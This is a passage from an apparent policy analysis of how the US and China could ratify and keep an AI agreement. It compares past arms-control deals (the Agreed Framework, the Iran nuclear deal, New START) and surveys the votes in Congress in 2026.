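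Weiss compared how China handled protests in two crises with the United States. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, the government let students besiege American diplomatic buildings. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, killing its pilot, the authorities prevented protests. She found that American officials drew conclusions about Chinese resolve from both decisions. A sceptical official could still dismiss a protest for which the government had provided the buses, but Weiss argues that even a protest with official help can escape control.

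Later experiments suggest that Chinese leaders have more freedom than this implies. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that Chinese citizens disapproved when their government failed to act after an explicit threat. But they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed, and they forgave restraint that the government presented as a step towards later success. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, found that leaders could reduce disapproval of a retreat with certain justifications, such as an appeal to China's image of itself as a peaceful country.

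All of this research concerns territory, bombings and other issues that people protest about. A crowd in Beijing seems unlikely to demand that the army keep autonomous weapons. The ratifiers of an AI agreement would mostly be officials and military officers, who disagree in private, so Weeks's third condition is the least likely to hold.

### Who could weaken a promise by Xi

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, formally ratifies treaties and important agreements, but it votes as the Party leadership wishes. The government sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty there more than two decades ago, and for years Chinese diplomats said that the legislature was still considering it. Foreign governments can reasonably conclude that the leadership has decided not to ratify the treaty before the United States does.

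Trouble within the leadership is most likely before a Party congress, where senior politicians compete for posts. The next is due in 2027. Rivals could use an unpopular concession to Washington against Xi or his allies, but no public record shows them preparing to do so over AI.

The People's Liberation Army answers to the Party, not the civilian government, through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice chairmen. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other, Zhang Youxia. These purges suggest that no general could openly veto a promise by Xi. They are weaker evidence that the army carries out his wishes, since a leader who trusted his officers would have less reason to keep removing them.

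China's civilian leaders have sometimes seemed not to know what the military was doing. In January 2011 the military made the first test flight of a stealth fighter, the J-20, hours before President Hu Jintao received Robert Gates, the American defence secretary. Gates asked about it and came away thinking that Hu and the other civilians had not known. As an outsider, he could have been wrong, and they may have known but hidden it. Xi has since tightened his control over the military.

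The army has reason to dislike a requirement for human approval of AI decisions, because approval takes time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Liao supports requiring human approval, but he warned that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The promise of human approval would then mean very little, even if a human still approved each attack.

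The army could therefore weaken a promise without refusing it, much as the Soviet General Staff did with its naval divisions. Officers could class an operation as minor if a rule covered only "major" ones, or say that a system only advises a commander if the rule covered autonomous weapons. Foreigners who discovered 813 tanks in a new coastal defence force had a list to check against, but no such list exists for software.

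There are also reasons to expect the army to cooperate. The Party has always insisted on controlling its soldiers, and political officers share authority with commanders throughout the force. A leadership that worries about the loyalty of its generals may not want to hand decisions to machines it understands even less. Liao, one analyst in Washington, was describing the army's interest in speed, not its reaction to any agreement. VOA does not report what any Chinese officer thinks of Xi's promise.

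Civilian ministries would matter more if an agreement covered companies as well as the armed forces. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied large energy projects and found that ministries and provinces of equal rank could stall one another, so officials had to bargain to make policy. Xi has since moved many decisions into Party commissions that he leads. The foreign ministry still has no authority over AI laboratories, which answer mainly to internet regulators and industrial planners, so other officials would have to turn any promise its diplomats negotiated into rules.

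### Chips and the value of an American concession

Advanced chips are an obvious offer for Washington to make in an AI deal. In November 2026 the best chip China could buy under an American licence was Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Xi has made self-reliance in chips a national campaign. The planners who run it, and manufacturers such as Huawei, would lose customers if Chinese companies could buy freely from Nvidia.

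Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was building its own supply. This is weak evidence of what Beijing wants, because Bessent was defending the administration's chip restrictions and cited no instructions from Chinese officials to companies. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs authorities had told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large technology companies.

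Officials therefore probably discouraged buyers for at least part of 2026, though they may have done so to gain bargaining power, to protect Chinese manufacturers or both. Buyers also had their own reasons to hesitate. A company that builds its data centres around American chips has to trust that Washington will keep allowing their sale, and the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again on 16 November.

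If the campaign for self-reliance does guide policy, it makes having no agreement easier for Chinese ratifiers to accept. Officials who want China to stop buying American chips will not give up much for permission to buy them. Bessent thinks that China is "probably many years behind" in chips. The further behind it is, the more its AI companies would gain from a deal, and the more they would disagree with the planners about it. Schmidt had allies in Bonn who wanted what the Americans were asking for. An American president might find similar allies among Chinese AI companies, but they have far less influence over Xi than the trade unions and officials who supported Schmidt had over him.

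### Xi's own account

Bessent also said that Xi, discussing military AI with Trump in Shenzhen in November, agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Neither VOA nor The Straits Times quotes a Chinese official confirming Bessent's wording, so it is unclear whether Xi thinks he accepted a rule for his own army or a general principle.

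Whether a promise is published affects ratification. When Xi met President Biden in Lima in November 2024, both governments published a sentence about keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese official who wanted to hold the army to that promise could quote it. After Shenzhen, an official would have had only an American minister's television interview to quote. Xi may have given the army private orders, or he may have left the promise unpublished so that nobody in Beijing would have to accept or oppose it.

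## Whether a leader can avoid ratification

An American president who expects to lose a treaty vote in the Senate can also try to avoid it by choosing another legal form for the agreement. The two-thirds rule applies only to treaties. The Constitution does not mention other kinds of international agreement, but Weston points out in *Executive Agreements* that presidents have made them since the early days of the Republic.

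### Four legal forms

| Form | Whose consent the president needs | What holds a successor to it | What Congress may still have to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | International law, until the United States withdraws | Money, and often a law to carry it out |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | The same | Money, if the approving law does not include it |
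| Agreement on the president's authority alone | Nobody in Congress | The same | Money, and any change to existing law |
| Political commitment | Nobody in Congress | Only the damage from breaking a promise | Money, and any change to existing law |

Nixon sought approval from both houses of Congress for SALT I's Interim Agreement, rather than submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. This route is easier in the Senate, where it takes 41 senators to block a bill but only 34 to block a treaty, although the House must also agree. A Justice Department opinion on the Medical and Public Health Law Site concluded that Congress can authorise a president to change American obligations substantially, even under an existing arms control treaty.

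Presidents often make practical military arrangements on their own authority. In 1972 the Nixon administration signed an agreement with the Soviet Union on how the two countries' warships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea. The agreement did not limit either side's weapons, and it remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved.

The first three forms are binding in international law, but none prevents a later president from withdrawing. President Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it, without asking the Senate to vote again. A treaty's advantage for a foreign government is mainly political, since a president who has won 67 Senate votes has shown that both parties can accept the deal.

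Foreign governments sometimes insist on a treaty for this reason. In November 2001 George W. Bush said that he and Putin could cut their arsenals on a handshake, without a formal agreement. Putin wanted a binding document. Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, also wrote to the administration to demand a treaty. Bush gave way and signed the Moscow Treaty in 2002.

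### The statute of 1961

Congress tried to block the easier ways around ratification when it created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961. The law's current text, in govinfo's *Policy formulation*, forbids action under any law that would "obligate" the United States to limit its forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner", unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes a further law authorising the limit.

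The statute therefore permits a treaty or an agreement approved by both houses. It is meant to prevent a president from accepting a binding arms limit alone, but its scope is open to dispute. The original version covered any limit on American weapons, and Congress later narrowed it to militarily significant limits without defining the phrase. A president might also claim to be acting under constitutional powers rather than under a law. Presidents can argue that the statute does not cover political commitments, because these do not legally "obligate" the United States.

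In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. Neither leader asked a legislature for approval, and the two announcements took thousands of weapons out of service faster than any treaty had. But they included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised.

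The statute also covers only American forces and weapons. It did not apply to the deals with North Korea and Iran, in which the other country limited its nuclear programme in return for fuel or sanctions relief from the United States.

### Oil for North Korea

In 1994 the United States came close to war with North Korea over Yongbyon, a complex where North Korea could extract plutonium for bombs from used reactor fuel. On 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva. North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and its plutonium plant under international inspection, and eventually to dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for North Korea to get two reactors less useful for making bombs, with a target date of 2003. Until the first one was finished, North Korea would also get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

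The Clinton administration treated the Agreed Framework as a political commitment and did not ask the Senate to approve it. But the agreement promised North Korea oil, and only Congress could appropriate the money to buy it. In a letter to Kim Jong Il, North Korea's leader, Clinton promised to use the full powers of his office to supply the reactors and the oil if other arrangements failed, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress".

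Republicans won control of both houses of Congress 18 days after the signing, and many of them thought the deal rewarded blackmail. The Pentagon paid for the first delivery of oil from an emergency fund. Congress then voted money every year, but often too little or too late, and the international consortium that bought the oil ran up debts. In 1998 Congress made further funding conditional on the president certifying North Korea's good behaviour, and required him to appoint a senior official to review the whole policy. Congress eventually provided about $400 million.

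South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay most of the cost of the reactors, so politicians in Seoul and Tokyo could also delay the deal. When North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in August 1998, the Japanese government suspended its contribution for several weeks.

By avoiding a treaty, Clinton avoided one Senate vote that he would probably have lost. He then needed a majority in both houses every year to fund the deal, from legislators who had never endorsed it. A treaty would have needed the same appropriations, but senators who had voted for it would have found it more awkward to refuse the money.

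### The enrichment dispute

The immediate cause of the Agreed Framework's end was uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, rather than late oil. The agreement named the plutonium plants that North Korea had to freeze but dealt with enrichment only indirectly. It committed North Korea to take steps towards carrying out a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both had promised not to have enrichment plants.

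In October 2002 American officials visiting Pyongyang accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. They reported that their hosts admitted it, but North Korea later denied having done so. The consortium stopped delivering oil after the November shipment, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

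American intelligence officials later became less sure how advanced the programme had been in 2002. North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges in 2010, but that does not show what it had eight years earlier. Defenders of the deal argue that North Korea began to hedge because the reactors were years behind schedule and American sanctions remained. Critics think it never intended to give up nuclear weapons. In Putnam's terms, the trouble over oil was close to involuntary defection by the United States. The enrichment programme, if American officials were right about it, was voluntary defection by North Korea.

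Ratification would not have prevented the second problem, although senators might have demanded a clearer ban on enrichment. The change of president also mattered. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, wrote in his memoir that the intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for" to shatter the agreement. An administration that wanted to keep the plutonium freeze might have dealt with enrichment separately.

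### Forty-seven senators write to Tehran

Barack Obama also chose a political commitment for the Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran reached with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on 14 July 2015. Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment, keep only a small stock of enriched uranium and admit inspectors, and the other governments agreed to lift nuclear-related sanctions. When a congressman asked John Kerry, the secretary of state, why the deal was not a treaty, he said that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

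Republican senators had already tried to use the lack of congressional approval against the deal. In March 2015, during the talks, Tom Cotton of Arkansas organised an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an agreement Congress had not approved, and that future Congresses could change its terms. Forty-seven of the 54 Republicans in the Senate signed, 13 more than it takes to defeat a treaty. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the letter propaganda and replied that a new American government would still have to honour the agreement under international law.

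Brezhnev had been able to satisfy the Jackson amendment with a concession, but Iran could not win over the 47 senators by conceding slightly more, because they questioned how long Obama's promise would last. If their letter affected the talks, it probably gave Iran more reason to ask for early sanctions relief.

### A law that reversed the burden

Congress also wanted a vote. Obama at first threatened to veto a bill giving it one, but then accepted a compromise, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *اتفاق إيران في مرمى «الكونغرس»* (2026), it passed with 98 votes in the Senate and 400 in the House. The Senate had earlier rejected an amendment that would have treated any deal as a treaty.

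The law covers any nuclear agreement with Iran that commits the United States to act, whether or not it is legally binding. The president must send the text to Congress within five days, with related documents, a report on verification and a certification that the deal serves American security. While Congress reviews the agreement, usually for 30 days, the president may not relax sanctions imposed by law. As the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) explains, a resolution of disapproval would stop the president from relaxing those sanctions but would not cancel the agreement. If Congress does nothing, the president can relax them.

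Under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015, opponents of the nuclear deal, rather than its supporters, had to find the votes. They needed 60 senators to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, and then 67 senators and two-thirds of the House to override a veto by President Obama.

On 10 September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate, two fewer than the 60 required. They were all 54 Republicans and four Democrats. The 42 senators on Obama's side were one more than he needed to prevent a final vote, but 25 fewer than the 67 he would have needed to approve a treaty.

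The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions in January 2016. By then Iran had removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. Iran could reverse some of these steps, but only with time and expense. Obama had mostly waived the sanctions, because Congress would not repeal the laws behind them. A president had to renew the waivers every few months.

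In October 2017 Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, refused to certify that continued sanctions relief was justified. Under the review law, this opened a 60-day period in which Congress could restore sanctions quickly by simple majorities. Republicans controlled both houses but did not act. On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and restored the sanctions himself, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

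Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw. American officials said they could not give one. Obama had avoided defeat in the Senate in 2015, but the opposition that made a treaty impossible also gave his successor a reason to withdraw.

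### Whether treaties last longer

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) compared treaties with executive agreements and found that the treaties lasted longer. His data came from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of binding agreements, and he treated an agreement as having ended when it dropped off the list.

His method, survival analysis, came from medical research on how long patients live. It compares the chance that treaties and executive agreements still in force will end in a given year. Small differences in that chance add up over time. If, hypothetically, 3 percent of treaties and 5 percent of executive agreements ended each year, about 54 percent of the treaties and 36 percent of the executive agreements would remain after 20 years.

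Nyarko attributes the difference to the political difficulty of obtaining the Senate's consent. A president who seeks it anyway shows that he takes the promise seriously, so a foreign government can rely on it more. Cambridge University Press' *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a blog post about the article, compares a treaty to a "pinky promise". If presidents stopped using treaties, they would lose this way of showing other governments which promises they meant most.

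Presidents choose the form of an agreement, which makes it hard to tell how much the form itself affects how long the agreement lasts. A deal that both parties like is easier to get through the Senate, and it would probably last longer under any form. Obama used a political commitment for Iran because most senators opposed the deal, and a deal with that much opposition was more likely to end when the presidency changed hands. Nyarko adjusts for differences such as who was president, but nobody can fully measure how much support an agreement had before the president chose its form. The treaties in his data might have lasted just as long if they had been executive agreements.

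Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who replied to Nyarko in 2019, notes that he uses long life as a stand-in for durability. The two can differ, since an agreement may drop off the list because its work is finished or a better one has replaced it. The SALT I Interim Agreement, for example, ended after five years because its drafters had set that term. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs*, asks why presidents should bother with treaties when Congress can approve a near substitute more easily.

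The study is also of little use for understanding nonbinding deals like the one with Iran, because its source, *Treaties in Force*, lists only binding agreements. The better-known arms deals allow a rough comparison.

| Agreement | Form | In effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Approved by both houses | 1972–1977 | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | Treaty | 1972–2002 | United States withdrew |
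| INF Treaty | Treaty | 1988–2019 | United States withdrew |
| Agreed Framework | Political commitment | 1994–2002 | Both sides stopped carrying it out |
| New START | Treaty | 2011–2026 | Expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | 2015–2018 | United States withdrew |

The treaties lasted longer, which fits Nyarko's finding. But six agreements are too few to separate the effect of the form from the effect of the partner. The Soviet Union and Russia had arsenals that the United States could not ignore, so American presidents had more to lose by abandoning those deals.

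### The case for a deal that may not last

Defenders of political commitments reply that the alternative is usually no agreement, and that a deal lasting several years may be much better than none. The Agreed Framework stopped North Korea from producing plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. It also kept about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs, under inspection until North Korea expelled the inspectors. If Clinton had insisted on a treaty and the Senate had rejected it, North Korea could have reprocessed those rods in 1995.

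The foreign government can also gain from a deal that it does not expect to last. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 points a year to the government, which must first dismantle equipment worth 25 points. If the next American president withdraws after two years, the government loses 5 points overall. If the deal lasts eight years, it gains 55. With an even chance of each, it gains 25 points on average and should sign.

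The foreign government would do better still by delaying some of the dismantling. If it can put off half the work until the third year, it will have given up only 12.5 points when a hostile president withdraws, and it will come out 7.5 points ahead. Doubt about the next president therefore encourages the foreign government to offer slower or more easily reversible steps, and the United States gets less in return in the early years.

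Critics add that a failed deal can leave both sides worse off. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the 3.67 percent the deal allowed and much closer to bomb grade. The United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026. Defenders can answer that these events resulted from Trump's decision to leave the deal, not Obama's decision to sign it, though the form Obama chose made leaving easier. On balance, the record supports the defenders on North Korea, where the freeze held for most of a decade. It is less clear on Iran, which had complied for under three years when the United States withdrew.

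### New START's limits after the treaty

New START, which limited each country's warheads and capped its deployed missiles and bombers at 700, expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which Biden and Putin had used in 2021, so another binding extension would probably have required a new agreement and Senate approval.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same. Neither government would have had to ratify anything, just as both had observed SALT II informally for years. But WSOC-TV's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires* reported that Trump wanted China to join, and that China refused because its arsenal was far smaller. The day before the treaty expired, the Russian foreign ministry said it assumed that neither side had any further obligations under it.

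A week later, Russia's position sounded different. Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026) reports that Trump had by then declined the offer, but that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Duma Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a "handshake deal" under which both countries would avoid doing anything drastic for six months while they talked.

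If there was such a deal, it produced little. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Washington had wanted a better agreement that included China, and that a source saw no dialogue under way. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported that on 11 November the leaders of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, regretted that nobody had put Putin's proposal into effect.

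Lavrov's statement in February was a conditional, unilateral promise that Russia could withdraw at any time. It was also hard to check. Inspections under New START had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Each country can still count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but it cannot easily see how many warheads each missile carries. An informal promise would not have restored inspections unless the two governments agreed to that separately. Putin had offered a form that did not need the Senate's consent, and Trump still refused, so the Senate was not the obstacle.

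### The 2026 memorandum with Iran

Trump soon made a very informal agreement himself. On 17 June 2026 he and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a three-page memorandum to end the war that had begun in February. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed not to change its nuclear programme during 60 days of further talks. The United States promised to begin lifting its naval blockade and to waive sanctions on Iranian oil immediately.

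The memorandum did not make clear whether it was legally binding. FDD's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), by the law professor Orde Kittrie, found that it used words such as "undertake", which usually signal a binding promise, but lacked the clauses on disputes and termination that a binding agreement normally has. Vice President JD Vance also spoke of "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some of them oral.

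The review law of 2015 was still in force. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who had championed the law as a senator, promised a House committee on 3 June that the administration would comply with it. On 16 June Trump said he was willing to send the deal to Congress, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (2026). He sent the text on 18 June. Kittrie reports that the administration evidently left out the related documents, verification report and certification that the law requires. On 22 June the Treasury issued a licence for Iranian oil sales, although the law appeared to forbid sanctions relief during the review.

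Republican senators disagreed about whether an Iran deal had to go to Congress. Lindsey Graham said the law required any nuclear deal to come to Congress. Josh Hawley told Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress* (2026) that the memorandum was only "a template for further negotiations". Mike Rounds thought Congress would have to vote on the final deal if the administration wanted more than "a political agreement", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*.

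Hawley's argument has some support. Before the text was public, the Congressional Research Service said that a bare promise to negotiate might fall outside the law. But the memorandum also contained Iran's promises not to build nuclear weapons and to keep its programme unchanged during the talks, as Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School pointed out in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*. He also rejected the argument that the law covered only the 2015 deal, saying that Congress had written it in general terms.

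The administration had its own legal opinion from the Justice Department, which Kittrie says it had not shown to Congress or the public. Vance said in Semafor's *Can the US waive sanctions on Iranian oil* that the opinion had made officials "quite confident" they could lift the sanctions temporarily. Goldsmith expected nobody to stop them. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, and few people could show a court that the waivers had harmed them personally. Compliance with the law therefore depended largely on the president's willingness to obey it.

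Bridgeman (2026), who supported the memorandum, argued in *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* that Congress should repeal INARA, because the alternatives were to prolong a disastrous war or to ignore the law. Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law on Reporting Iran* (2026) instead called on Congress to demand compliance.

The deal began to break down before the argument was settled. The memorandum said that Iran would arrange safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, free of charge for 60 days. Iran took this to mean that it could manage the traffic and perhaps charge tolls later, while the United States said the strait must stay open to everyone without fees. When ships began using a separate route along Oman's coast, Iran attacked them, according to WTOP News' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026). The Treasury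 revoked the oil licence on 7 July, and Trump called the deal "over" the next day. Neither government had formally scrapped it, according to Del Valle and Dymova's *US-Iran peace agreement in limbo after renewed strikes, sanctions*.

The licence had lasted 15 days. The normal review would have run until 18 July, so a president who followed the law would never have lifted the oil sanctions. That would have broken the promise to waive them immediately. Trump could have avoided that conflict by making the memorandum take effect only after the review.

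Congress did not cause the collapse, and a review probably would not have prevented it. The two governments had publicly contradicted each other about tolls before the signing but signed anyway. A longer review might have made them settle the point, or it might have prolonged the war by delaying the ceasefire. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported on 1 December that mediators were still trying to restart the talks. The same day, Trump told reporters that the United States no longer wanted an agreement with Iran "in any way, shape, or form", according to Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*.

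## What a US–China AI deal would need in Washington

Trump has also relied on informal understandings with China over AI. He and Xi Jinping have reached three since September 2026, and Congress has not voted on any of them. They commit the two governments to very little. A deal that limited what American companies may build would need far more consent at home.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology. The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although the White House said both leaders had agreed to the new term, according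 to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

The White House did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent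 was saying by 11 November that the dialogue had begun.

The third understanding dates from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is not in any written statement, and Bessent worded it in three ways in one television interview. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the third would allow a general to order an offensive and leave every later choice to software.

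The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention a rule for military operations. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

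In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi issued a narrow but clear statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden needed nobody's consent because this was already American policy. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had promised to keep a human "in the loop".

Trump may need the Pentagon's consent. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean that a person approves each attack. In June 2026 Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Officers will follow the directive rather than remarks in a television interview, so the Shenzhen understanding will change little in the American armed forces unless someone writes it into their rules.

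Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and AI regulation is likely to be among the subjects, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' report citing the South China Morning Post. Trump's position is unclear. He told Fox News after Shenzhen that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

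### What each kind of deal would need

Congress matters more as a deal moves from talking to limiting what companies do. The table assumes that the president wants the deal.

| Possible deal | What Congress would have to provide | Who else could obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Almost nothing | Agencies that prefer not to share information |
| Human control of major military operations | Nothing, if the promise is not legally binding | The Pentagon |
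| Shared incident reports | A law making companies report | AI companies and intelligence agencies |
| Cap on training runs | A law binding companies | AI companies and courts |
| Inspection of data centres | A law giving inspectors access | Data-centre owners and courts |
| Relaxed chip exports | Nothing now, but a change in the law if the pending bills pass | The Commerce Department |

Kennedy set up the first hotline with Moscow in 1963 without a Senate vote, and Trump could do the same with Beijing. Sharing incident reports would be harder, because the government can pass on only what it knows. Congress has not yet passed a law requiring AI companies in general to report incidents to the federal government. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a reporting programme in the House's defence bill that would cover only the Pentagon's own systems.

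Several bills would go further. On the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require incident reports from the leading AI companies and let the government stop a model in an emergency (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would also require reports, along with outside reviews. But Congress moves slowly on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan had to split their original draft into 11 bills because it concerned as many as eight House committees, and that none of the bills had reached the House floor by September.

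A president might try to restrict AI companies without a new law. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. Lau and colleagues write that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, a legal software company sued, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month. This suggests that a president can quickly stop the release of a model. A years-long ban on training models would be a much larger step, and courts would probably want clearer authority from Congress.

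Inspections would raise constitutional questions too, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. Congress addressed this problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention by passing a separate law in 1998, a year after the Senate approved the treaty. The law let international inspectors into American chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refused. The first inspections of American industry took place in 2000, three years after the convention took effect.

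### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every Democratic senator supported a treaty that Trump signed, he would still need the votes of 11 Republican senators. With the same Democratic support, an ordinary law to carry out an agreement would need only four, to reach the 60 votes that end debate.

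Congress cannot make an agreement with China if the president does not want one. It could pass AI rules for American companies over his veto, but Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that this takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives would have to join them against their own president. Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, then added that "we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026).

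These totals assume united parties, but both parties are divided on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. In September she circulated a letter among House Democrats asking Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules, according to *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026). In October her fellow Democrat Ted Lieu appeared with Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act. Both favoured a "kill switch" for dangerous systems but rejected a general slowdown, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

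Wiblin counts Republicans Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among the leaders of the push for Congress to act. The FRONTIER Act's authors have begun to split. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to allow stricter state laws and may go ahead without Obernolte. They add that some incoming Democratic committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. A law to carry out an agreement could stall in any of these committees.

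Some senators have asked for a formal agreement with China. The day before the Washington summit, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators wrote to Trump asking for talks on testing, human control of autonomous systems and technical means of checking that both countries complied, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The 17 signatories are about a quarter of the number of senators needed to approve a treaty. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* describes a framework for AI legislation that Cantwell published in October, which includes international cooperation agreements.

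### The concession Congress is taking away

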